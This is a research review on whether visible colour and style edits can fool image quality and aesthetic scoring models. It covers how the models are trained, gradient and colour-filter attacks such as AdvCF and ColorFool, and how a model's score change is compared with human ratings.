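# Can ordinary colour and style edits fool image quality and aesthetic scoring models?

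## How image scoring models work and how they can be attacked

Image scoring models take a photograph and return a number that estimates how people would rate it. *Beyond Absolute Scores* (Jia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that phones use these scores to pick the best shot, and that developers of image generators use them to filter training data or as a reward during training. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds recommendation systems, where a wrong score can promote a poor picture. All of these uses assume that the score follows human judgement. It is less clear whether it still does after someone has warmed the colours, lifted the shadows or applied a filter. Most research on fooling these models has used pixel changes too small to see, and those results are weak evidence of how the models respond to visible edits.

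A quality model predicts how people would rate an image's technical quality, meaning how free it is from flaws such as noise, blur and compression marks. An aesthetic model predicts how attractive people would find it. *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) makes a similar distinction between low-level degradation and emotion and beauty. A crisp, well-exposed photo of an empty car park should score well for quality and badly for aesthetics, while a soft, slightly grainy portrait taken through a misted window may do the reverse. Some programs judge quality by comparing an image with a clean original, but a website that ranks its users' photos has no original. It needs a model that works from the image alone, which researchers call no-reference or blind assessment.

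Raters do not separate image quality from aesthetic appeal as cleanly as the definitions suggest. *KonIQ-10k* (Hosu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared the ratings of ordinary crowd workers with those of 11 freelance photographers. Among the images on which the two groups disagreed most, the crowd rated 27 lower than the photographers did, and 11 of those had a shallow depth of field, with a sharp subject against a blurred background. The crowd treated the blur as a fault, while the photographers saw it as an artistic effect. Faded or strongly tinted colours could plausibly divide raters in the same way.

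### From ratings to training targets

Image quality and aesthetic scoring models both learn from human ratings. Researchers ask many people to rate each image and average the ratings to get a mean opinion score. Training then adjusts the model until its output for each image is close to that score. The ratings are the model's only source of information about human taste, so its scores depend heavily on who the raters were and what they had in mind.

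KonIQ-10k, Hosu and colleagues' image quality dataset, holds 10,073 photos from a large public collection, each with at least 120 ratings on a five-point scale from bad to excellent. Of the 2,302 crowd workers, 1,459 passed the checks, which included test questions based on the photographers' answers. Some people never use the ends of a scale, so Hosu and colleagues stretched each worker's ratings to a common range of 1 to 100. The average ratings from two random halves of the workers put the images in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

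The instructions listed the faults workers should consider: noise, JPEG artifacts, aliasing, lens and motion blur, over-sharpening, wrong exposure, colour fringing and over-saturation. Part of what a colour edit changes therefore counts as technical quality, and a quality model may be right to mark down a garishly saturated photo. Hosu and colleagues discarded the extremes, then chose photos that covered a wide range of brightness, colourfulness, contrast and sharpness. A very strong edit can therefore produce an image unlike any in the set.

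The standard dataset for aesthetics is AVA (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012). It contains about 255,000 photos from DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter themed contests and rate one another's entries from 1 to 10. Each photo has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210. Scores vary with the contest theme, and "Despair", "Fear" and "Bored" have some of the lowest averages. The dataset also includes photos with strong colour treatment, with 1,301 labelled "duotones" and 949 labelled "complementary colors". Training on AVA therefore exposes a model to unusual palettes, mostly ones that a photographer chose with some care.

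Murray and colleagues kept the full spread of votes for each photo as well as the average. Photos with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional in style or subject. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46, close to the middle of the scale, with a variance of 5.27. Many voters found it funny and, judging by the comments, others may have found it rude.

### NIMA and its successors

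NIMA (Neural Image Assessment) is a Google model that later attack experiments use as a target. Talebi and Milanfar started with a network that could already recognise objects in photos and replaced its last layer with one that has ten outputs, one for each rating from 1 to 10. A function called softmax makes the outputs positive and makes them add up to one, so each can be read as the share of voters who would give that rating. They then trained the whole network on AVA.

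Training minimised an error called the earth mover's distance, which compares the running totals of the predicted and real shares. Predicting a 9 for voters who chose 5 gives a larger error than predicting a 6, whereas a standard classification error would treat the two mistakes alike.

NIMA's score is the mean of the predicted distribution, μ = Σ s × p(s), where p(s) is the predicted share of voters at rating s. Suppose the model puts 10% of voters at 4, 30% at 5, 40% at 6 and 20% at 7. Then

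μ = (4 × 0.1) + (5 × 0.3) + (6 × 0.4) + (7 × 0.2) = 5.7

A photo that divides people can have the same mean. If 20% of voters rate it 2, 20% rate it 4, 30% rate it 7 and 30% rate it 8, the mean is again 5.7, but the standard deviation is 2.3 instead of 0.9. Sorting photos by the mean alone ignores that difference. Another common practice is to label every photo with a mean above 5 as high quality. If an edit moved every share in the first example down by one rating, the mean would fall to 4.7 and the photo would lose that label.

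The average scores of AVA photos cluster around 5.5, so many are close to the cutoff of 5. Even on unedited photos, the most accurate version of NIMA put only 81.5% of the AVA test set on the correct side of 5, and its ranking of those photos had a rank correlation of 0.612 with the voters' ranking.

Scorers from 2025 and 2026 build on vision-language models, large models that take images and text as input and write text as output, so they can critique a photo as well as score it. ERNIE-Image-Aes, from *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), began as ArtiMuse, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, and was trained further on an in-house set of ratings. Many newer scorers also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers for the same image and a formula rewards the better ones, for instance those closer to human ratings, so that such answers become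 more likely. Jia and colleagues name Q-Insight, VisualQuality-R1 and Aes-R1 as examples. Their own scorer, RED-Aes, learns largely from photos paired with edited versions, including colour-graded ones, and its reward depends only on the order in which it ranks the versions. Other vision-language models judged which version looked better, and on 500 sampled pairs their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.74 with people's. According to an ICML 2026 paper, *When Attributes Disagree*, most current aesthetic models still learn one overall score, which can mix brightness, colour and sharpness together. Because these newer scorers work differently from NIMA, an attack that succeeds on NIMA may not work on them.

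### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. For a scoring model, that means an image whose score changes even though people's opinion of it does not.

Attackers usually fool a scoring model by following the gradient of its score. A computer represents a colour photo as a list of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size NIMA takes, has 150,528 of them. The gradient is a second list of the same length, giving the rate at which the score would rise if each number in the image went up slightly. An attacker uses it to adjust the image while the model stays fixed, whereas developers use gradients in training to adjust the model while the images stay fixed.

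The simplest recipe takes a single step. In the form that Liu and colleagues use for quality models, the change to the image is

Δx = −ε × sign(∇f(x)) to lower the score, and
Δx = +ε × sign(∇f(x)) to raise it,

where x is the image, f(x) its score, ∇f(x) the gradient and ε a small number. Every value in the image moves by the same amount, up or down, whichever helps. Each effect is minute, but they all push the same way. If a change of one level in a single value shifted the score by 0.00001 on average, a change of one level in all 150,528 values would shift it by about 1.5 points. Random noise of the same strength would do very little, because its effects would mostly cancel.

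That sum treats the score as a straight-line function of the pixels, which is roughly true only for small steps. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) gives the repeated step as x(t+1) = x(t) + α × sign(∇J(x(t))), where J measures the error in the model's output and α is the step size.

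An attacker with no limit could replace the photo with a different one, so experiments let each pixel value differ from the original by at most ε. If ε is 8/255, a value can shift by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. This setting is still used, for example in the defensive training of *BiRQA* (2026), a model that compares an image with its original.

People are assumed to judge an image the same way as long as changes to it stay within the bound, but that assumption is shaky for image scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* that visible noise rarely changes what a photo depicts, so an object recognition program should still give the same answer. The noise does lower the photo's quality, however, so a quality model is right to lower its score. One attack they show stays within the 8/255 bound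 but leaves plainly visible speckle.

To address this, the researchers made a series of altered versions of each photo, with more or less visible changes, and asked observers whether each version looked identical to the original. They counted a change as invisible if observers failed to detect it 75% of the time. Among the versions with invisible changes, they kept the one whose predicted quality changed most. All four quality models they tested were vulnerable even under this stricter rule, and this finding is much better evidence than one based on a pixel bound alone.

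A pixel bound also excludes most ordinary editing. A brightness slider that raises every value by 30 levels makes almost four times the change an 8-level bound allows, yet few viewers would find the result odd. Colour-filter attacks search over the settings of such a slider, so they need a different kind of limit.

### White-box, black-box and transfer

An attacker can compute a gradient exactly only with full access to the model, which is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the scores, or nothing at all. An attacker who can see scores can change the image a little, submit it, keep whatever helped and try again. This works but is slow. According to Liu and colleagues, existing attacks of this sort on quality models take nearly 10,000 submissions for a single image.

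An attacker who cannot query the target model can compute the change against a different model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. It is often the only option for someone trying to manipulate a ranking system whose owner keeps the model private.

Pixel noise designed to fool one quality model has tended to work badly on others. Zhang and colleagues found that images which fooled one of their four models did not fool the others, and concluded that each model has its own flaws. In 2025, Liu and colleagues averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the image and over several source models, so that the quirks of any one model mostly cancelled out. They then masked the parts of the noise likely to be visible. On KonIQ-10k and a second dataset, their attack transferred markedly better than earlier ones. Poor transfer is therefore partly due to the attack method,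 and keeping a model private protects it only partly.

### The 2017 observation

An early sign that aesthetic models have this problem came from *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, in which Murray and Gordo (2017) trained a model on AVA and tried to find which parts of a photo drove its predictions. For each test photo, they set a target distribution of ratings slightly better or slightly worse than the model's prediction. They then kept the model fixed and changed the photo step by step along the gradient to move the prediction towards the target.

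Murray and Gordo could lower scores further than they could raise them, and in fewer steps. On most photos they could still raise the mean score, sometimes by a point or more. The changes to the photos were invisible whether the score rose or fell. On untouched photos the model's mean squared error was 0.279, which means a typical error of about half a point, so a one-point gain is roughly double the typical error.

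Murray and Gordo concluded only that aesthetic models are "somewhat vulnerable". They focused more on where the changes fell, which was often on faces and foreground objects. They ran a white-box attack on their own model using pixel noise, and reported no success rate or test with viewers. The experiment shows that an aesthetic score can change by a meaningful amount while the photo looks the same, but it doesn't show whether visible colour edits can also change the score.

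Later papers treat the subject as new. Zhang and colleagues called their 2022 work on quality models "one of the first attempts". In the same year, in a revised version of their paper on colour filters, Zhao and colleagues wrote that they knew of no research on how vulnerable aesthetic models are to adversarial images. This overlooks both the 2017 result and *MediaEval 2019* (2019), a paper on hiding private photos from a scene-recognition program. That paper had already used NIMA's gradients to keep the altered photos attractive. In one of its attacks, the noise ruined the look of the photos but the NIMA score fell only from 4.26 to 3.98, which is the opposite of the failure in the 2017 experiment.

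## When a changed score is a mistake

When noise is too faint to see, people cannot tell the altered photo from the original. Their opinion of it doesn't change, so a large change in the model's score is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they had observers check that their changes were invisible. The reasoning fails when an edit is visible. Someone may like a warmer, brighter version of a photo more or less than the original, and the model's score should change with that opinion.

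This problem rarely arises in object recognition research, since a cat with a green tint is still a cat. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual measure of robustness in that field, which checks the model's answer on the altered photo against the original photo's label. A mean opinion score can't be reused this way, because the tint might lower the photo's score by a point and a half, and the only way to find out is to ask people to rate the tinted version.

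### What it takes to show that a model was fooled

To claim that a colour edit fooled a scoring model, someone has to show that

1. the model's score moved,
2. people's opinion of the photo stayed put or moved the other way, and
3. the gap between the two is bigger than normal disagreement among raters would produce.

Checking how an edit changes the score takes seconds, because it only requires running the model twice. Checking how it changes people's opinion takes time and money, so researchers are tempted to use a model instead. *Towards In-Context Tone Style Transfer with a Large-Scale Triplet Dataset* (Deng, She and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 presets (saved bundles of editing settings), applied them to photos, and kept a result only if an aesthetic model scored it no lower than the original. That may be a sensible way to clean up 100,000 examples, but it assumes that the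 model scores visible edits as people would. If the model wrongly marks down faded photos, the filter removes them from the dataset without anyone noticing.

*A Computational Approach to Relative Aesthetics* (2017) reports that the votes for a typical photo in AVA, the dataset of contest photos, have a variance of 2.08. Individual voters therefore differ a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on the ten-point scale. The average of 210 votes is much steadier, with a standard error of 1.44 / √210, or about 0.1. If two separate groups of 210 people rate the original and the edited version, chance alone will rarely push their averages more than 0.3 points apart. With five people in each group, that margin grows to about 1.8 points, which would hide almost any effect worth finding. Having the same people rate both versions helps, because a harsh rater will score both of them lower.

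### Model change minus human change

The comparison between model and people fits into one number:

error = (M₂ − M₁) − (H₂ − H₁)

M₁ and M₂ are the model's scores for the original and the edited photo, and H₁ and H₂ are the average human ratings on the same scale. An error of zero means the edit changed the model's score and the human rating by the same amount. A negative error means the model underrated the edit, and a positive error means it overrated the edit.

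Suppose a street photo starts at 5.8 with both the model and the raters, and someone makes three different edits to it.

| Edit | Model's score | Average rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, slightly faded tone | 5.8 → 4.8 | 5.8 → 5.9 | −1.0 − 0.1 = −1.1 |
| Strong green cast | 5.8 → 4.8 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −1.0 − (−1.1) = +0.1 |
| Very heavy saturation | 5.8 → 6.5 | 5.8 → 5.2 | +0.7 − (−0.6) = +1.3 |

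The warm tone and the green cast each lowered the photo's score by exactly one point. That drop is correct to within a tenth of a point for the green cast, well inside the 0.3 that chance could produce. But it is wrong by more than a point for the warm tone, which people liked slightly better than the original. A site that hides photos scoring below 5 would hide the warm version. The model makes the opposite mistake with the saturated version, raising the score for an edit that viewers dislike.

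An unchanged score can also be a mistake. If people's ratings drop by two points and the model's score stays the same, the error is +2.0. A model that ignored colour completely would be immune to colour-filter attacks, but it would misjudge many photos.

The formula only measures how closely the change in the model's score after an edit matches the change in people's ratings. If the model scores a photo half a point too low both before and after the edit, that error cancels out. This is mostly an advantage, but it can give odd results. Suppose a model gives 6.8 to a photo that people rate at 5.8, and an edit that people hardly notice lowers the model's score to 5.8. The error is −1.0, even though the final score is correct.

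Quality metrics may make sizeable errors even when nobody is trying to fool them. For *Image enhancement dataset for evaluation of image quality metrics* (2022), five ordinary users improved a set of photos as they saw fit, and observers rated the results online. The researchers then tested 38 quality metrics and found low to average agreement with the observers' ratings.

### Indistinguishable, unsuspicious, acceptable, appealing

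Work on visible edits often fails to distinguish four properties of an altered photo. They are easiest to tell apart by the question a viewer would have to answer about each.

| Property | Question for the viewer | Does the viewer need the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Can you tell these two images apart? | Yes |
| Unsuspicious | Does this look like an ordinary photo? | No |
| Acceptable | Would you share this? | No |
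| Appealing | How much do you like this? | No |

Gilmer and colleagues separated indistinguishable changes from unsuspicious ones and asked which real attackers need. They looked for a product or service where an attack would only work if nobody could see the change, and found no compelling example. In one of their cases, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright check. The audience will put up with obvious cropping as long as it can watch the fight. Someone who uploads a photo to a site that ranks by score is in a similar position, since visitors never see the original.

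A plausible edit changes an image's colour, tone or style enough that anyone comparing it with the original would notice, but anyone who saw the edited image alone would take it for ordinary photo editing. The content must stay the same. Deng and colleagues draw a similar line for what they call tone style transfer, which may change colour, brightness, contrast and saturation but must not change objects or structure. Under this definition, people don't have to like the result or be willing to share it.

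An edit can also make a photo more appealing but less acceptable. Bakhshi, Shamma and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 users of Flickr's mobile photo-sharing app for *Why We Filter Our Photos and How It Impacts Engagement*. One wanted no filter on a picture of a frog because the point was to show that actual frog. Another left group shots unfiltered because they were meant to capture a moment. A filter might well have made those pictures prettier but, to their owners, less fit to share.

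Only appeal bears directly on an aesthetic score, because aesthetic models are built to predict ratings of appeal. If an edit is indistinguishable from the original, we know without collecting ratings that the change in human rating, H₂ − H₁, must be about zero. The other properties don't tell us this change. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, aimed for unsuspicious images and asked people which of two attacked versions they would rather share. The answers rank the attacks by acceptability, but someone can be willing to share a version that they would rate a point below the original.

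### How far edits move human opinion

The clearest experimental evidence that editing changes appeal comes from *Aesthetics without Semantics* (Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 40 university students use a simple editing program to make 919 randomly selected nature photos as beautiful as possible and 872 as ugly as possible. Each image then got 100 ratings from crowd workers, on a scale from 1 (very ugly) to 5 (very beautiful). Most of the photos edited to be ugly got low ratings, and most of those edited to be beautiful got medium or high ratings.

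Parraga and colleagues also recorded the students' steps for uglifying photos and applied them at random to 2,951 others. Many of those also came out ugly, so it seems possible to spoil a photo with little attention to its content. However, some of the tools went far beyond plausible editing. The students could invert the colours, add noise or scramble the image, and the ratings do not separate those edits from milder ones. Parraga and colleagues also compared the groups as a whole, so their results do not show how much a typical edit changed a photo's rating.

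Parraga and colleagues found that, among unedited photos, more colourful ones got slightly higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.20. When they added the edited photos, the correlation flipped to −0.22, because the students had made photos ugly both by draining the colour and by exaggerating it. Contest datasets such as AVA contain few really ugly pictures, so a model trained on them could plausibly learn a rule about colour that holds for decent photos but fails on heavily edited ones.

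Photo-sharing sites provide much more data, but it is weaker evidence. In the same 2015 study, Bakhshi and colleagues analysed 7.6 million Flickr photos. After controlling for follower count and similar factors, they found that filtered photos were 21% more likely to get views and 45% more likely to get comments. Filters that added warmth, contrast or exposure were associated with the largest gains.

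The effect of filters on views depends on what the photo shows. Bakhshi, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Filtered Food and Nofilter Landscapes in Online Photography*, repeated the analysis on 4.9 million photos and sorted them by content. They report that filtered nature photos are 18% less likely to get views, but that figure leaves out the general boost from filters in the same model. When both terms are included, filtering is associated with about 54% more views for photos of people, 40% more for food and 2% more for nature. Filtered nature photos also collected more favourites than unfiltered ones.

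None of this shows that the filters themselves made people like the photos. Some of the 2015 interviewees said they only filtered photos worth the effort, such as pictures of special people, so filtered photos may have been better or more interesting to begin with. A comment may also be a greeting to a friend. The 2019 paper rules out causal claims, and the figures suggest only that ordinary filters don't generally put viewers off.

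### Four hard cases

A popular filter is a plausible edit almost by definition, since millions of people have seen it, but it has no fixed effect on a photo's appeal. In *Photo Filter Recommendation by Category-Aware Aesthetic Learning*, Sun, Chao and colleagues (2016) applied 22 Instagram-style filters to 1,280 photos from AVA and collected 42,240 comparisons between filtered versions. Which filter people preferred depended on the subject, with warm tones doing well on portraits because they flatter skin. Deng and colleagues likewise found that one preset often gives visibly different results on different photos. Showing that a model misjudges a particular filter therefore requires human ratings for each kind of photo. Sun and colleagues' data can't provide these ratings, because their workers never compared a filtered photo with the original.

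Black-and-white conversion removes all the colour from a photo, yet hardly anyone finds it suspicious. In Sun and colleagues' comparisons, it gave portraits a vintage charm but removed the main attraction of flower photos. Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed one Flickr user who had used it on a photo of a bar with a 1920s theme, and another who had used it to bring out the roughness of a dried-up lake. If an aesthetic model scores both a portrait and a tulip one point lower after conversion, the change may be a mistake for the portrait but correct for the tulip. A change in a quality model's score is harder to justify for either photo, because the conversion adds no blur, noise or compression marks.

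A deliberately faded look is harder to judge because viewers disagree about it. Some of the interviewees loved sepia and aged effects, while others, mostly serious hobbyists, found them artificial. On Flickr, ageing filters were associated with slightly more views and slightly fewer comments. Fading a photo might widen the spread of its ratings while barely changing the average, and a model that outputs only an average could not show that. Low contrast usually counts against a picture. In Parraga and colleagues' study, students lowered the contrast to make photos ugly and raised it to make them beautiful. A model that marks down faded photos has therefore learned something true about photos in general, and the mistake, if there is one, is in applying it to a photo that was faded on purpose.

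Whether a model is wrong to score a more saturated sunset higher depends on how far the saturation has gone. Bai and Reibman (2018) describe visual quality as an upside-down U, rising with a little enhancement and falling once the enhancement passes some peak. People seem to agree on where the peak is. In *How Good is Too Good?* (Azimian, Torkamani Azar and Amirshahi, 2021), observers adjusted images until any further enhancement would have made them worse, and they stopped at similar points whether they started from a low-contrast or a high-contrast version. Both papers deal with exposure or contrast, so applying them to saturation is a guess, though Parraga and colleagues' colour results suggest the same pattern. On this view, a model is correct to raise its score as the sunset gets a little richer. If the score keeps rising after people think the picture is getting worse, the error grows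 with each further increase in saturation.

### Does taste vary too much for any of this?

All these cases assume that there is a human opinion for the model to get wrong. A sceptic could reply that people disagree about beauty too much for the average rating to represent a shared opinion.

People do disagree about how good an image looks. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reanalyses several sets of ratings, including AADB, a dataset of about 10,000 photos. Differences between the photos' average ratings explained 46% of the variation, and the leftover, which includes personal taste, was another 46%. For a set of artworks, the leftover was 62%. Carelessness doesn't explain all of this leftover, because each person's preference for abstract over figurative art was almost the same in two halves of the collection (a correlation of 0.96). *Beautiful secrets* (2022), which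 summarises earlier psychology experiments, reports an average correlation between two observers of 0.46 for real-world images and 0.20 for abstract ones. Brugman, Wysokiński and Larson (2018) concluded from their work on photo enhancement that automatic aesthetic scoring does not infer individual preferences well enough.

Scoring models predict the average rating of a group, not what an individual prefers. A couple of hundred raters are enough to estimate that average to within about a tenth of a point, even when they disagree with one another. But the average describes only the group that produced it. A model might be correct about an edit for casual viewers and wrong for professional photographers, so anyone who claims a score is wrong has to say whose ratings they are using.

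Other evidence comes from asking people to compare two pictures instead of rating one. For *Will People Like Your Image?* (2016), researchers showed 700 random pairs of photos to five people each and asked which photo was more pleasing. The five mostly agreed, and agreed more when the photos' scores were further apart. *EZCAM* (2026), a benchmark for automated photography, reports the same pattern in 2,220 judgements from 37 people. Of the 1,609 clear preferences, 88% were for the view with the higher aesthetic score. This rate was 79% when the scores were half a point to a point apart, and between 93% and 97% when they were further apart. However, the other 611 answers were "similar" or "cannot judge", and the pairs showed different camera views with no colour editing.

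Models and people should agree more easily when comparing a photo with its own edit, since a fondness for dogs or mountains affects both versions equally. The best support for this comes from RED-20k, the set of edited pairs that Jia and colleagues built to train their scorer. Five people, some of them professional designers, checked its model-made labels. The rank correlation between people and labels was 0.74 for differences between an image and its edit, and 0.68 for absolute scores. The advantage is modest, and the edits changed composition as well as colour. Jia and colleagues had also built the main set only from pairs in which all the judging models rated the edit as an improvement. The 0.74 therefore shows agreement about how much an edit helped, but it barely tests whether models and people agree on which edits do harm.

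People's tastes still differ when they compare images instead of rating them. In a small test with five usable raters, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing artworks took about half as long as rating them (14 seconds against 25 for the beauty of abstract works), but agreement between raters still ranged from 0.26 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues also found that favourite filters differed widely in a pilot with students of similar age and background who all used Instagram.

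The main dataset from that project allows a rough estimate of how much people agree about filters. Each filtered version of a photo appeared in three comparisons. If the workers had chosen at random, an average of 2.75 of the 22 versions would have won all three. If everyone had shared a single ranking of the filters for that photo, the average would have been 5.5. The actual average was 3.7, closer to the result for random choices.

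If a model lowers a photo's score by 0.3 for a filter that half the viewers like, nobody can say that it is wrong. But a model can be called wrong if it scores an edited photo a full point lower than the original when four out of five people prefer the edited one.

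## How colour and style attacks are built

A colour-filter attack takes an edit with a limited number of settings, such as a tone curve, and finds the settings that change a model's output the most. Researchers have designed several since 2018, mainly to fool classifiers, models that name the object or scene in a photo. The attacks differ in which colours they change and how they keep the result from looking odd.

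The Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF) is the attack closest to ordinary photo editing. Zhao and colleagues based it on the colour curves that people adjust in Photoshop and Lightroom.

### A tone curve made of straight pieces

A tone curve is a graph that gives an output brightness for every input brightness. If the graph is a straight diagonal line, the photo stays as it is. AdvCF scales brightness to run from 0 to 1, divides that range into K equal pieces, and gives each piece a positive weight θ that sets how steeply the curve climbs there. For a brightness x in piece k, the output is

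F(x) = (θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁) / θ_sum + (K × x − (k − 1)) × θₖ / θ_sum

where θ_sum is the total of all the weights. The first part adds up the climb over all the pieces below x. In the second part, K × x − (k − 1) measures how far x is through its own piece, from 0 at the lower edge to 1 at the upper edge.

Suppose there are four pieces with weights 1, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.

| Input | Piece | Calculation | Output |
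|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | First (0 to 0.25) | 0 + (0.8 − 0) × 1/5 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | Second (0.25 to 0.5) | 1/5 + (1.6 − 1) × 2/5 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | Fourth (0.75 to 1) | 4/5 + (3.2 − 3) × 1/5 | 0.84 |

This curve darkens everything below a brightness of one third and brightens everything above it. The second piece is twice as steep as the others, so tones in that range gain contrast. The biggest change is at 0.5, which becomes 0.6. This shift of about 25 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale is roughly three times the limit in a typical pixel-noise attack.

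The filter processes the red, green and blue channels independently. If all three channels use the curve above, a mid-grey pixel gets lighter but stays grey. If only the red channel uses it, the same pixel goes from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), and the greys in the photo turn slightly red.

Every pixel goes through the same curves, so two pixels that matched before the edit still match afterwards. A clear sky stays even, and the outlines of objects stay where they were. Because all the weights are positive, the curve always rises, and the brighter of two values in a channel stays brighter. Pixel noise preserves neither the matches nor the brightness order, since it can push identical neighbours in opposite directions. Anyone who knew the weights could also draw the same curve in photo software and get nearly the same picture.

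### Searching for the weights

The search starts with every weight at 1/K, which leaves the photo unchanged. It then repeats four steps, up to 100 times in the main experiments.

1. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − α × g / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and α is the step size.
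3. Clip the weights, so that any weight below 1/K goes back up to 1/K and any weight above ε/K comes back down to ε/K.
4. Apply the new curve to the original photo and run the model on the result.

The loss is the number the attacker wants to lower. For a classifier, it is the margin by which the correct answer beats the best wrong answer. Once the margin drops below zero, the classifier gets the photo wrong. The same loop works on a scoring model if the score replaces the margin. Zhao and colleagues tried this on NIMA, but it was much less successful than pixel noise.

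AdvCF needs one gradient entry for each weight, combining the effects on all the pixels that weight influences, whereas a pixel-noise attack needs one for every value in the image. At the default setting of 64 pieces, the search adjusts 64 numbers per channel, compared with 89,401 pixel values per channel in a 299 by 299 photo. The fourth step always goes back to the original photo, so the final picture results from a single edit, however many rounds the search took.

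Only the ratios between weights affect the curve, so keeping every weight between 1/K and ε/K means that no piece can be more than ε times as steep as another. Zhao and colleagues set the bound ε to 16 by default and argue that it doesn't need to be tight, because the filter keeps colours uniform even when the changes are large.

A bound of 16 is very loose and still allows implausible edits. If the darkest fifth of the pieces have the maximum weight and the rest have the minimum, the curve turns a brightness of 0.2 into 0.8, so deep shadows become highlights. Photo software could reproduce this edit, but few people would take the result for normal editing.

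With the default settings, AdvCF fooled Inception-V3, a widely used classifier, on 88.7% of 1,000 photos and took about 12 seconds per photo. A looser bound or more pieces raised the success rate. Using 8 pieces instead of 64 cut the time by a quarter and the success rate by 15%. When the researchers picked weights at random within the same bound instead of using the gradient, the attack was much weaker, even with ten times as many tries.

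*Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) describes an earlier version of the attack, which used the same curve with weights that add up to 1. It added a penalty to the loss, λ × Σ(θᵢ − 1/K)², instead of clipping. The penalty grows as the weights move away from their starting value, which discourages strong edits but doesn't rule them out. The bound in the later version defines exactly which curves are allowed, so researchers can loosen it step by step and measure the effect on a model.

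### Steering towards an Instagram style

A curve that fools a model may still look ugly. The 2020 paper suggested guiding the search towards a popular filter, and the later paper developed this into a separate variant. Its loss is

L(F(x)) + λ × ‖F(x) − x_style‖²

where L is the classifier's margin from before and x_style is the same photo after an ordinary Instagram-style filter. The second term adds up the squared differences between the attacked photo and the filtered one over all pixel values. The search still starts from the original photo and still changes only the curve, so the result imitates the filter only as far as a curve can.

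Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, which pulls the image fairly weakly towards the filter. If every value in a 299 by 299 photo differs from the target by 0.1, the squared differences add up to about 2,680, but the penalty is only 0.27. The classifier's margin can easily be several points, so the search can move well away from the chosen style when that helps to fool the model.

The researchers tested two styles, Nashville and Toaster. The classifier named 95.1% of the original photos correctly. Ordinary filtering lowered this to 86.2% for Nashville and 87.8% for Toaster, and the guided attack lowered it to 8.7% and 8.5%. The attack's search found damaging curves that gave a broadly similar look to the ordinary filters. Testing a scoring model on a few popular filters could therefore miss harmful edits that resemble them. Zhao and colleagues used example images to support the claim that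 the guided versions look appealing, and their user study covered only the unguided attack.

### Other ways to keep colours believable

A tone curve takes no account of what is in the photo. Sun, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2022) object in *ALA* that colour filters can produce purple rivers and green skies. Their attack applies the same kind of piecewise curve to lightness, leaves colour alone, and keeps the result between the darkest and lightest values in the original photo.

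ALA drops the rule that the curve must always rise. Sun and colleagues argue that real lighting can make a dark corner brighter than its surroundings, so a photo in which light and dark areas swap places need not look suspicious. Without the rule, the search tended to flatten parts of the curve, which merged different tones into bright patches that looked overexposed, so the researchers added a penalty for flat pieces. A falling piece reverses light and dark across part of the range. Ordinary editing rarely does this, so ALA's changes to tone are less natural than its changes to colour, which do look natural.

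*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces ReColorAdv, which also puts every pixel through one function but can be more selective than a tone curve. AdvCF treats each channel separately, so a grey pixel and an orange pixel with the same red value get the same new red value. ReColorAdv changes each pixel based on its whole colour, so it can shift the oranges and leave the greys almost untouched. It stores a new colour for each point on a three-dimensional grid of colours, and for a colour between grid points it blends the values at the eight surrounding points.

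Two restraints keep the result looking natural. One caps how far a colour can move along each axis, and the other penalises moving similar colours in different directions. If the greens in a photo get lighter, the yellow-greens should too. Laidlaw and Feizi got more realistic results when they measured colour in CIELUV, a system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. When colour was measured as ordinary red, green and blue values, the same attack left bright green marks on one example.

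Other attacks take the content of the photo into account. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, in *ColorFool*, use a segmentation network, which labels each region as sky, wall, person and so on, and then shift the colours of each region at random. They work in Lab, a colour system that separates lightness from two colour scales, one from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. Lightness stays the same. The limits on colour depend on the region:

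- people keep their original colours
- vegetation must stay between green and yellow
- sky and water must stay between green and blue
- everything else can turn any colour.

The first shifts are small, and the allowed size grows with each failed attempt until the classifier's prediction changes. ColorFool therefore needs repeated queries to the model but no gradient. It depends heavily on the segmentation, though. Sun and colleagues point out that if the segmentation network splits a sea into two regions, the regions may end up different colours. The colour ranges are also crude. Taken literally, the rule for skies would shift an orange sunset towards blue.

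Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, replaced fixed rules with a network that had learned to colour black-and-white photos. Their attack, cAdv, keeps only the lightness of a photo and has the network recolour it from colour hints, usually 50. The search adjusts the hints and their positions. cAdv takes its starting hints from the areas where the network is most certain of the colour, such as a road, which is nearly always grey. This holds those areas close to the original and leaves more freedom elsewhere, such as on an umbrella, which could be any colour.

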